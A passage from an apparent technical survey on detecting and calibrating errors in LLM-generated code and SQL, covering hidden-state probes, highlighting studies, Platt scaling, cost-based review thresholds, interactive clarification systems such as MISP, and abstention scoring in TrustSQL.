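Klassert trained probes on the generator's hidden states. For judging whole programs, a single token near the end of the output was usually enough, and using more tokens did not consistently improve results. With Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90. On BigCodeBench, where tasks depend on software libraries, the best probes for four generators reached only 0.64 to 0.73. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.69.

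Finding the faulty line in a mix of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. When Klassert kept only faults of up to three lines, 1.2% of Qwen3-Coder's lines were wrong. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.73, but with so few wrong lines, false alarms would far outnumber the errors caught. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, stayed below 0.1.

He then gave the probes only programs that had failed their tests, and asked how often at least one faulty line was among the highest-ranked ones:

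| Ranking method | Qwen3-Coder, top line | Qwen3-Coder, top three | GPT-OSS-20B, top line | GPT-OSS-20B, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token score in the line | 62% | 81% | 49% | 71% |
| Score of the line's last token | 57% | 74% | 34% | 62% |
| Random order | 38% | 59% | 19% | 38% |

The 81% is less impressive given that a random order reaches 59%. In Qwen3-Coder's failed programs, 42% of all lines counted as faulty, because many repairs rewrote large parts of the program. In GPT-OSS-20B's failed programs, only 17% of lines counted as faulty, and the probe's result was nearly double that of a random order, but that comparison is based on about 80 test programs.

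These results suggest a procedure with two stages:

1. Score the whole output, and deliver it if the score is on the safe side of the threshold.
2. If it isn't, rank the lines and send the program to a reviewer with the top three marked.

The second stage handles a smaller set of programs, in which faulty lines are much more common. Klassert tested it on programs already known to be wrong, so his figures don't include the first stage's mistakes. The 1,000 outputs from the beginning give a rough idea of the combined effect. The gate stopped 150 of them, of which 70 were wrong and 80 were right, with no faults to find. If the ranking works as well as it did for Qwen3-Coder, the three marked lines include a fault in 57 of the 70 wrong outputs and no fault in the other 13.

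A reviewer who reads only the marked lines before approving the program would also miss those 13, raising the number of misses from 30 to 43. The marks are useful for deciding where to start reading but not when to stop. A system can also use step scores without a reviewer, by asking the user about each uncertain decision while it builds a query, or by delivering a program with the uncertain parts removed.

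### Whether highlighting helps programmers

Even an accurate ranking helps only if people use it well. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three small Python tasks, starting from a faulty solution by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. One solution had no highlights. In another, the researchers highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694. In the third, they highlighted the tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when repairing the same solution. They chose the cut-offs so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

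| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Average share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23% | 47% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help on any measure. The model had often assigned low probability to harmless choices, such as a variable name or how to begin a statement, and high probability to its errors. In one task, the only mistake was an extra "0" at the end of the output, but the highlights were on correct words such as `if` and `return`. One participant ignored all the highlights because there were so many.

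Highlighting what others had edited made people about 10% faster than highlighting low-probability tokens, and they concentrated their changes on the marked places. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, as could the time saved compared with no highlights. The time limit may have hidden part of the effect, because 70% of participants ran out of time without these highlights and 44% did with them.

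These highlights came from people who had already repaired the same program, so no detector could produce such good ones for new code. Even so, in the task with the extra "0", deleting the highlighted character let the program pass the participants' tests, but it still failed in one special case. Three of nine people with these highlights submitted that version, about the same proportion as in the other groups, but they did so faster. There were too few participants to tell whether the highlights made them less careful.

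Participants also complained that a highlight didn't tell them whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line. A newer tool, *HiLDe* (2025), gives programmers more guidance by letting them replace the model's choice with an alternative. In a user study, participants' code had an average of 2.67 security flaws with the tool and 3.89 with an ordinary assistant. They deliberately corrected insecure code 42 times, and 71% of those corrections happened with *HiLDe*. The study counted security flaws, so its results may not apply to programs that are secure but answer the wrong question.

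## Turning a score into a probability of error

Most of the scores described so far are useful mainly for ranking which queries are more likely to be wrong. They don't show whether a doubtful query has a 5% or a 50% chance of being wrong, and an analyst would treat those two cases very differently. Some scores are expressed as probabilities but don't match how often the outputs are right. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026), GPT-4o answered 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables and stated its confidence in each answer. The stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but only 76% of the answers were right.

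### A good ranking with wrong probabilities

Suppose a detector scores ten queries, five of which are wrong, and gives only two different values:

| Stated chance of error | Queries | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

There are 25 pairs of one right and one wrong query. The detector orders 16 of them correctly, orders one incorrectly and ties on eight. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. But its stated probabilities of error add up to two expected errors, and five of the queries are wrong. A gate that delivered every query with a stated probability of error below one in three would deliver all ten.

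Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. It sorts the outputs into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed share of errors in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |stated_b − observed_b|

Here that gives 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.30.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one:

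Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

The four wrong queries given a 30% probability of error contribute 0.49 each, and the right one contributes 0.09. The wrong query given 10% contributes 0.81, and the four right ones contribute 0.01 each. The total is 2.90. Dividing by the ten queries gives a Brier score of 0.29, and lower scores are better.

Whether 0.29 is good depends on how often the generator is wrong. If the error rate is r, giving every output the probability r produces a Brier score of r(1 − r), which is 0.25 here. The Brier skill score, which Gros and Devanbu used for lines of code, is the improvement over that guess:

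Skill = 1 − Brier score / (r(1 − r))

For the detector this is 1 − 0.29/0.25 = −0.16, so its probabilities are worse than useless despite the good ranking. The table compares them with two alternatives:

| Prediction | ECE | Brier score | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own (30% and 10%) | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for every query | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

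Predicting the average error rate for every query gives an ECE of zero but doesn't show which queries are more likely to be wrong. A low ECE therefore means little without a skill score or an AUROC. Small positive skill scores can still be useful. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

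### Platt scaling

When a detector ranks well, a team can keep the ranking and correct the numbers. The usual method is Platt scaling, which works with odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance of error has odds of 0.25, or one to four. The method has four steps:

1. Collect scored outputs with known labels that played no part in training the detector.
2. Convert each score s to log-odds, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)).
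3. Find the two weights, w₀ and w₁, for which p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = w₀ + w₁ × logit(s), makes the observed labels most probable. This is logistic regression with one input.
4. Use the same formula and weights on new outputs.

In the example, the scores 0.3 and 0.1 have log-odds of −0.85 and −2.20, and the best weights are w₀ = 3.13 and w₁ = 2.05. For a score of 0.3, z = 3.13 − 2.05 × 0.85 = 1.39, or a probability of 80%. A score of 0.1 becomes 20%, and a new query with a score of 0.2 would get 57%. Changing w₀ shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, and changing w₁ spreads them out or pulls them together.

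As long as w₁ is positive, Platt scaling never changes the order of the outputs, so it can't improve AUROC. When Voss rescaled the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B, ECE fell from 0.315 to below 0.05, but AUROC stayed at 0.518, hardly better than guessing. It rose to 0.619 only when he added new information to the regression, such as table size and question complexity.

An alternative, isotonic regression, replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps that never go down. It can follow more complicated patterns, but it needs more labelled data and overfits more easily.

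Either method estimates the probability that an output will be labelled as an error, which may differ from the probability that it is one. If faulty reference queries cause 5% of correct outputs to be labelled as errors, the rescaled probabilities will include those false errors.

### Rescaling the probability of a whole query

Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested whether rescaled token probabilities could replace asking a model whether the query is right. After isotonic regression, the product of Llama 8B's token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.185 on Spider (lower is better), compared with 0.220 for GPT-4's stated probabilities and 0.237 for Llama 8B's own judgement of whether the query was correct. Of the models asked, only the larger Llama 70B did better than the product, with a score of 0.175. On BIRD, the product scored 0.189 and Llama 70B's judgement 0.174.

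They also tested whether a scaling fitted on some databases works on others. They accepted a query only if its rescaled chance of error was at most 10%, and compared scalings fitted on other databases with scalings fitted on questions about the same database:

| Benchmark | Scaling fitted on | Accepted queries that were right | Right queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | other databases | 90% | 41% |
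| Spider | the same database | 86% | 57% |
| BIRD | other databases | 73% | 3% |
| BIRD | the same database | 65% | 9% |

On BIRD, 27% to 35% of the queries with a stated chance of error of 10% or less were wrong. These shares are rough because so few queries passed, but they are far above 10%. Fitting the scaling on the same database mostly let more correct queries through and didn't make the accepted ones more likely to be right. With Llama 70B and a scaling fitted on other databases, the share of accepted Spider queries that were right ranged from 73% on one database to 100% on several others. A company with several databases should therefore check the calibration on each of them.

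### Adding the frequency of each clause

A single probability for the whole query doesn't use the structure of SQL. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, count how often each clause of the displayed query appears in other samples:

1. The generator writes ten queries by random sampling and ten by beam search, a procedure that looks for the most probable queries.
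2. The query with the highest probability becomes the answer.
3. A parser splits all the queries into clauses.
4. Each clause in the answer gets a frequency, the share of samples that contain the same clause.
5. A logistic regression combines the frequencies with the query's token probability, using z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m. (The same formula can combine the scores of two judges.)

If six of ten samples for the sales manager's question leave out DISTINCT, the faulty SELECT clause has a frequency of 0.6, while the FROM and WHERE clauses may both be at 1.0. The regression can learn that an error is more likely when the SELECT clause has a low frequency than when a clause of another kind does.

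The researchers fitted the weights on about 1,000 labelled questions per benchmark and tested them on others. Raw token probabilities were badly calibrated for every generator:

| Benchmark and generator | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, with clauses | AUROC, raw or Platt | AUROC, with clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-3B | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
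| BIRD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error. Adding the clause frequencies also improved the ranking, which matters more for choosing which queries a person should check. On BIRD, the Brier scores correspond to a skill of 0.07 for both Llama models with Platt scaling alone, and of 0.15 and 0.14 with the clause frequencies. For example, one question asked which county had the most closed schools, and the generated query listed every closed school. Platt scaling alone gave the query a 54% chance of error, and adding the clause frequencies raised that to 81%.

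The method uses 20 samples per question. In the three Llama tests, the ten random samples alone ranked queries about as well as all 20, but for T5-3B most of the gain came from beam search.

A score can be well calibrated on average and still be poorly calibrated for a particular kind of question. Platt scaling gave most of the T5-3B queries an error probability of around 20%, but 8% of the queries for easy questions and 47% of those for the hardest were wrong. The ECE was 0.062 overall but 0.155 on the hardest questions, where adding clause frequencies reduced it only to 0.135. If a team's users ask mostly hard questions, an average over a mixed benchmark will make the system look safer than it is.

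### Calibration on generated programs

In an early study of calibration on code, Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE across all models, tasks and scores from 0.32 to 0.03.

Much of that improvement came from predicting the average. If a score is unrelated to correctness, Platt scaling gives almost every output the overall error rate as its probability of error, and ECE falls to nearly zero. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse. They tried six scores on the lines that GPT-3.5 completed, and four, including the model's stated confidence, had a skill of 0.00 after scaling. The highest skill on any task was 0.15, for the product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities on HumanEval.

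Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. On one of them, BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061. But CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of the tasks, so predicting a 93.5% chance of error for every program also gives 0.061. The scaled probability's skill, which measures improvement over that constant prediction, was 0.001. Skill never exceeded 0.041 for any of the four models or four scores tested on either benchmark.

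The problem was the scores themselves, since none of the 17 uncertainty measures that Rathnasuriya and Yang compared had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model. Rescaling cannot separate right programs from wrong ones that have the same score. Scores based on what sampled programs do, like the one He and colleagues tested, rank programs better, so rescaling them can give more informative probabilities. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested only four small models and did not cover agents that run and revise their code.

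Finer-grained scores can help when a program differs from an existing one in only a few places. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, studied bug repairs, security fixes and changes made in response to reviewers' comments. Of the five scores they calibrated across 14 models, the lowest token probability worked best. Fitting a separate Platt scaling for each group of similar examples reduced the calibration error further, mostly for the changes reviewers had prompted.

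All of these methods need labels. Spiess and colleagues found that Platt scaling could need more than 64 labelled outputs to beat the average guess, and that results kept improving into the hundreds. When they fitted a scaling on one set of short Python functions and reused it on another, average skill dropped only from 0.14 to 0.12. But average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 when they fitted the scaling on completed lines and used it on whole functions. GPT-3.5 got about 33% of the lines right but 65% to 72% of the functions, so the scaling fitted on lines greatly underestimated how likely the functions were to be correct.

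### Unfamiliar databases and unanswerable questions

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested how well detectors work when the questions or databases differ from the generator's training data. Three of the four tests used a corrected version of Spider, with new databases, new query structures or longer queries than in training. The fourth used EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, some of which the database can't answer.

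Their score for most generators was the highest entropy of any token in the query. The detector fitted two bell curves to these scores, one for right and one for wrong queries, and rejected a query if its score suited the second curve better. It had a sample from each new condition to learn from, which many deployed systems wouldn't have. These are the results for T5-3B:

| Test | Wrong without the detector | Wrong outputs caught | Right but rejected, share of all requests | Selective risk with the detector |
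|---|---|---|---|---|
| New databases | 29% | 82% | 44% | 17% |
| New query structures | 26% | 61% | 34% | 20% |
| Longer queries | 72% | 85% | 17% | 49% |
| Hospital records | 29% | 92% | 9% | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate, because the results varied widely between training runs. On new databases, the detector caught most errors but also rejected more than half of the correct queries. It did even worse on new query structures when checking a GPT-4 system. The system answered 86% of the questions correctly, and the detector rejected nearly all of those correct answers.

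The hospital results look much better partly because the task was easier. Somov and Tutubalina found that the detector caught queries written for irrelevant questions more often than wrong queries for questions the database could answer. The generators' uncertainty was usually higher for questions with no answer than for answerable questions they got wrong. A test set with many irrelevant questions can therefore make a detector look better at finding silent errors than it is.

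Isotonic regression gave every generator its lowest average Brier score across the four tests. For T5-3B, it reduced the score from 0.170 to 0.106, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.108. The probabilities matched the observed error rates well on the hospital records but remained unreliable in the other three tests, even though the researchers had fitted them on examples from the same conditions.

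### When a better generator replaces the old one

Suppose a team calibrates a detector on a generator that is wrong on 30% of requests, then switches to one that is wrong on 5%. A score that used to mean a 60% chance of error must now mean a lower chance. If one condition holds, the team can calculate the new probability without refitting the detector.

The condition is that wrong outputs still score as wrong outputs did before, and right ones as right ones did. Suppose 60 of the old generator's 300 wrong outputs and 40 of its 700 right ones had this score. The same proportions for the new generator give:

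| Generator | Wrong, with this score | Right, with this score | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 300 wrong, 700 right | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| New: 50 wrong, 950 right | 10 | 54 | 16% |

The score is still 3.5 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones, but there are far fewer wrong outputs. In general,

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new error rate / odds of the old error rate)

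The old odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The odds of the two error rates are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The new odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.053/0.429 = 0.184, which is a probability of 0.16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this correction from Bayes' theorem, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives a form of it for any number of classes. For a detector with Platt scaling, the correction subtracts 2.10 from w₀ and leaves w₁ unchanged.

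The correction doesn't fix a score that was already badly calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that it leaves any error in the log-odds the same size. For example, if the original probability was 0.60 but should have been 0.70, the corrected one will be 0.16 when it should be 0.22.

The team also has to estimate the new error rate. If it labels 200 random outputs and finds ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.7% and 9%, which puts the corrected probability between 0.09 and 0.26.

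The larger problem is that a better generator probably won't meet the condition. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a change in how common each class is, which this formula can correct, from a change in the relationship between the evidence and the label, which is generally hard to correct. A better generator is likely to cause both. It avoids many of the obvious mistakes that used to receive high scores, such as filters that match nothing, and its remaining mistakes look more like correct queries.

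This makes the corrected probability of error too low for the outputs that the gate is most likely to deliver. An old score of 0.10 becomes 0.013 under the formula. If scores this low are now twice as common among wrong outputs as they were before, the true figure is about 0.027, so about twice as many of these outputs are wrong as the formula predicts. For high scores, the corrected probability is too high. If the share of wrong outputs with the score that used to mean a 60% chance of error has fallen from 20% to 10%, the true figure is 8%, not 16%.

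Rathnasuriya and Yang measured such changes by comparing two models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. For OpenCoder, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The average for passing programs shifted by a similar amount, so a given score no longer corresponded to the same probability of error. For DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC of the average token probability went from 0.44 to 0.57. Higher confidence was a weak sign of failure before the training and a weak sign of success afterwards, a reversal that adjusting for the error rate could not correct.

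A team can test the condition with a labelled sample from the new generator. AUROC depends only on how the scores of right and wrong outputs are distributed, so a clear change in AUROC means that the condition has failed. But the condition can also fail with little change in AUROC, as it did for OpenCoder, whose scores shifted while its AUROC barely moved. To catch such shifts, the team can also compare the typical scores of right and wrong outputs before and after the switch. If they have changed, the team needs to refit both weights on new labels. At an error rate of 5%, it would have to label about 2,000 random outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

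## Setting the threshold: questions asked against errors missed

Whether a person should check a query with a 5% chance of error depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a missed error would do, so even a well-calibrated probability isn't enough to decide.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, C the cost of checking it and M the cost of a miss. The check can be a question to the user or a review by an analyst. Delivering the output unchecked has an expected cost of p × M. A check that finds every error costs C, whether or not the output is wrong. The gate should therefore ask when

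p × M > C, or p > C / M.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and a miss wastes 60 minutes of somebody's work. The gate should then send a person any output with more than a 3.3% chance of error (2/60). Among outputs with exactly that chance, people check 30 for each error they find, which takes the same 60 minutes that a miss would waste.

If a check catches only a share k of the errors, the others still do their damage. Checking then costs C + (1 − k) × p × M, and the threshold rises to C / (k × M). With k at 70%, that is 2/42, or 4.8%. Reviewers who sometimes spoil a right output raise the threshold further:

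| Cost of a check | Cost of a miss | What the check achieves | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 60 minutes | catches every error | 3.3% |
| 2 minutes | 60 minutes | catches 70% of errors | 4.8% |
| 2 minutes | 60 minutes | catches 70%, spoils 1% of right outputs | 6.1% |
| 20 seconds | 60 minutes | catches every error | 0.6% |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | catches every error | 20% |
| 2 minutes | 8 hours | catches every error | 0.4% |

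One threshold therefore rarely suits every use of the same system. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for software that reads financial documents. Its version of the rule assumes that review leaves a fixed chance of error r, so the threshold is r + C / M. If that sum reaches 100%, review is never worthwhile.

The rule also shows what a detector is worth. The detector in the first example flagged 150 of 1,000 queries, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. At two minutes per check and 60 per miss, the total cost in minutes is:

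| Policy | Checks catch every error | Checks catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Check the 150 flagged queries | 2,100 | 3,360 |
| Check all 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 3,800 |

If the analyst catches every error in the queries they check, a query is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 3.3%. Of the unflagged queries, 3.5% are wrong, so checking every query is slightly better than checking only the flagged ones. If the analyst catches only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 4.8% and the unflagged queries are no longer worth checking.

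The detector is more useful once the generator improves to 20 errors in 1,000 queries. The total time spent on checks and missed errors is then 562 minutes if a person checks only the 101 flagged queries, compared with 1,200 if nobody checks any and 2,000 if someone checks them all, assuming perfect checks. Only 14% of the flagged queries are wrong, but that is still about four times the threshold.

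### The cost of a wrong probability

Suppose the detector estimates a 1% chance of error for each of 100 queries, but the true figure is 10%. The gate delivers them all unchecked because 1% is below the 3.3% threshold. Ten are wrong, and people lose 600 minutes to those errors. Checking all 100 would have taken 200 minutes, so the bad estimate wastes 400 minutes, or four per query.

Overestimating the chance of error wastes less time than underestimating it. If the detector's estimate is 10% and the truth is 1%, the team spends 200 minutes on checks to avoid losing 60. An estimate of 10% for queries that are wrong 40% of the time does no harm, because the gate checks them either way. Given these figures, a team should test calibration most carefully around 3.3%, where small errors in the estimate change the decision, and among the outputs that the gate delivers unchecked.

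### How alarms on single steps add up

A system that can ask a person about each step of a query needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that checks the whole query once. If the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps, a correct query with ten independent steps has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of passing without an alarm, so the system interrupts about 40% of correct queries. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. The system interrupts fewer correct queries if false alarms tend to fall on the same ones.

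Small risks add up across the steps of a query. If each of ten steps has an independent 3% chance of error, no step reaches the 3.3% threshold, but the query is wrong 26% of the time. Errors then waste almost 16 minutes per query on average, so a two-minute check of the whole query is well worth making. Asking a two-minute question about each step would take 20 minutes, which is more time than it could save. A system that scores steps should therefore also estimate the risk of the finished query.

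### MISP: asking about uncertain steps

Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, brought earlier systems that question their users into a single framework. Semantic parsing is the translation of ordinary sentences into a formal language such as SQL. Their framework, MISP, works with any parser that builds a query step by step, where a step might be choosing a column or a comparison:

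1. The parser makes its most probable choice for the next step.
2. If the probability of that choice is below a threshold p*, the system asks a yes/no question about it, such as whether it should return information about the column "place". Templates supply the wording.
3. If the user says yes, the parser moves on to the next step.
4. If the user says no, the system bars that choice, and the parser continues from the same point with its next-best one. The user can reject up to three alternatives, after which the system goes back to its original choice.

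The system needs no extra training, because the parser supplies the probabilities and the alternatives. But the templates limit what the system can ask. No template covers DISTINCT, so the system could not have asked the sales manager whether to count each customer once.

Yao and colleagues tested MISP on WikiSQL, a collection of 80,654 simple questions about single tables from Wikipedia. They used two parsers, SQLNet and the stronger SQLova, and a simulated user who answered according to the reference query. If three corrections in a row failed, the simulated user gave up and the parser finished alone. Accuracy here means execution match:

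| When the system asks | SQLNet, accuracy | SQLNet, questions per query | SQLova, accuracy | SQLova, questions per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.1% | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Probability below 0.5 | 72.2% | 0.42 | 87.9% | 0.21 |
| Probability below 0.8 | 77.9% | 1.10 | 91.4% | 0.49 |
| Probability below 0.95 | 82.4% | 1.71 | 93.9% | 0.77 |
| Every step, up to 3 alternatives | 90.0% | 7.05 | 97.4% | 6.52 |
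| Every step, up to 10 alternatives | 94.8% | 7.45 | 99.1% | 6.59 |

An earlier system, DialSQL, asked 2.4 questions per query and produced the exact reference query 69.0% of the time. MISP, using the same kind of parser, asked 1.1 questions per query and reached 72.9%.

A table like this lets a team choose a threshold even when the parser's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the team knows how much time a question takes and how much a missed error wastes. For SQLova, raising the threshold to 0.5 and then to 0.8 took about eight extra questions for each additional right answer. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 took about 11, and going from 0.95 to asking about every step took 164. If a question takes two minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, the best of these settings is 0.95, since the 11 questions take about 23 minutes and the 164 take more than five hours. If a yes/no question takes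 only 20 seconds, 164 of them take 55 minutes, so asking about every step roughly breaks even.

### Questions that can't help

Some questions are unnecessary because the parser's choice was already right. For SQLova, 28.9% of the questions concerned right choices at a threshold of 0.8, and 18.4% did at 0.5. Yao and colleagues also tried a detector that ran the parser ten times with random parts switched off and asked a question when the probabilities varied a lot. It asked about as many questions as the 0.8 threshold did, but 50.4% of them concerned right choices. Execution accuracy was still nearly the same with a budget of 0.4 questions per query, at 90.2% with the probability threshold and 90.1% with the random runs.

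A question about a wrong choice can also be wasted. On the more complex queries in Spider, a parser called SyntaxSQLNet matched the structure of the reference query only 19.0% of the time. About three questions per query raised that to 26.8% with the probability threshold and 29.0% with the random runs. Even asking about every step, with up to ten alternatives, raised it only to 52.2% and took nearly 15 questions per query.

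On Spider, only about a quarter of the questions triggered by the probability threshold had any chance of improving the query. Another 12.8% concerned choices that were already right, and around 60% concerned wrong choices that the system couldn't repair, because either the right option was too far down the parser's list or an earlier mistake had already made every option wrong. In the cost rule, k is therefore the share of errors that the question repairs, which can be far smaller than the share it finds.

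### Real users instead of simulated ones

Yao and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with three graduate students who had only a basic knowledge of SQL. The students worked on 100 questions for each parser. They saw the question and the table's column headings:

| | SQLNet, WikiSQL | SQLova, WikiSQL | SyntaxSQLNet, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 66.0% | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| Simulated user | 81.0% | 95.0% | 29.0% |
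| Students | 71.7% | 88.0% | 23.0% |
| Students who also saw the table and the reference query | – | 93.7% | – |

(The Spider column gives exact match, the others execution match.)

The whole gain disappeared with SQLova. The students often couldn't tell what the original question meant, so they answered the system's questions wrongly. In 80% of the cases where a student and the simulated user disagreed, the question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong. When the researchers showed the students the table's contents and the reference query, accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the accuracy with the simulated user.

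Real users know what they meant, so they should do better than the students did at first. But they don't see a reference query, and they may not understand a question about a column. SQLova's gain with real users is probably between the two student results. Most later studies also use simulated users, so their gains may also be smaller with real users.

### Measuring accuracy against user burden

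Language models don't have to build queries from fixed steps, but a system can still ask its user for help and count how often it does. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support*, define two quantities:

- user burden, the share of requests on which the model asks for help;
- improvement, the rise in accuracy over all requests thanks to that help.

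Lowering the threshold for asking moves a system along a curve from never asking for help to asking on every request. Suppose help on every request would raise accuracy from 40% to 60%. A system that asks on a random half of the requests gains ten percentage points on average, and one that chooses well gains more. Wu and colleagues scale the area under the curve so that random asking scores 0.5.

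They used BIRD's written hints as the help. Each model judged whether it needed the hint, and the probability of "Yes" served as the score. The researchers varied how much the model could see when it decided:

| Information | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the model's own query | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
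| The same, with the query's result | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The scores can't be compared between models, because their scaling depends on how much each model gains from hints. Seeing the query result helped every model, and four of the seven tested were no better than random without it. If running the query takes little compute, the system should therefore run it before deciding whether to interrupt the user.

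Wu and colleagues also separate a model's ability to detect that its query is wrong from its ability to use help to correct it, which the curve combines. When GPT-3.5 had its own query but no result, it detected its failures better than chance but asked for help on queries that the hint often didn't fix. The two effects nearly cancelled out. MISP had the same difficulty on Spider, where most of its questions were about real mistakes that the parser couldn't repair.

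These models are old, but a current one also gains less from each additional question. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 vague requests with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each. Opus could solve all of them when given every clarification. It answered 22.8% correctly without asking any questions, 64.9% when told to ask two per request, and 88.9% when told to ask ten.

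At the ten-question setting, Opus asked about 9.5 questions, of which 4.8 addressed a known ambiguity, 2.9 were unimportant and 1.8 had no answer. Raising the setting from two questions to ten added roughly 30 questions for each additional right answer. At two minutes a question, that is about an hour, so the extra questions save time only if a miss would waste more than an hour.

When Opus decided when to stop, it asked an average of 2.3 questions and got 74.3% right, which suggests that a flexible number works better than always asking two. On a second set of 225 requests, the seven methods that Li and colleagues compared asked between 1.7 and 3.6 questions on average. The method that asked the most was no more accurate than the unassisted agent, which asked 2.0. A second copy of Opus played the user throughout, and real users might be less patient and less clear.

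### Penalties for wrong answers

A system that can't ask anybody has to choose between delivering an answer and withholding it. For that case, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, score each response as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that the database can't answer;
- refusing a question that it could answer earns 0;
- a wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question, costs c points.

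If an output has a probability p of being wrong and the penalty for a wrong output is c, delivering it earns (1 − p) − c × p points on average, which is positive when p < 1 / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the system should deliver anything with less than a 50% chance of error. Penalties of 4, 9 and 10 lower the limit to 20%, 10% and about 9%. This limit differs from the rule for checks because withholding a wrong answer carries no penalty, whereas a check takes two minutes whatever it finds. If the question may be unanswerable, the limit is slightly lower, since refusing could then earn a point.

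Some test prompts now include such rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only above a stated confidence, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. It pairs 75% confidence with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.

Half of the test questions in *TrustSQL* are unanswerable, so a system that refuses everything scores 50 out of 100 at any penalty. The table shows what GPT-3.5 scored on 952 questions about flights, with different ways of deciding when to refuse. The last column follows from the other two:

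| When the system refuses | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 10 | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o rejects the question | 88.9 | −2.5 | 87 |
| Five samples don't all agree | 66.2 | 41.0 | 24 |
| GPT-4o rejects the question or the query | 54.5 | 51.4 | 3 |

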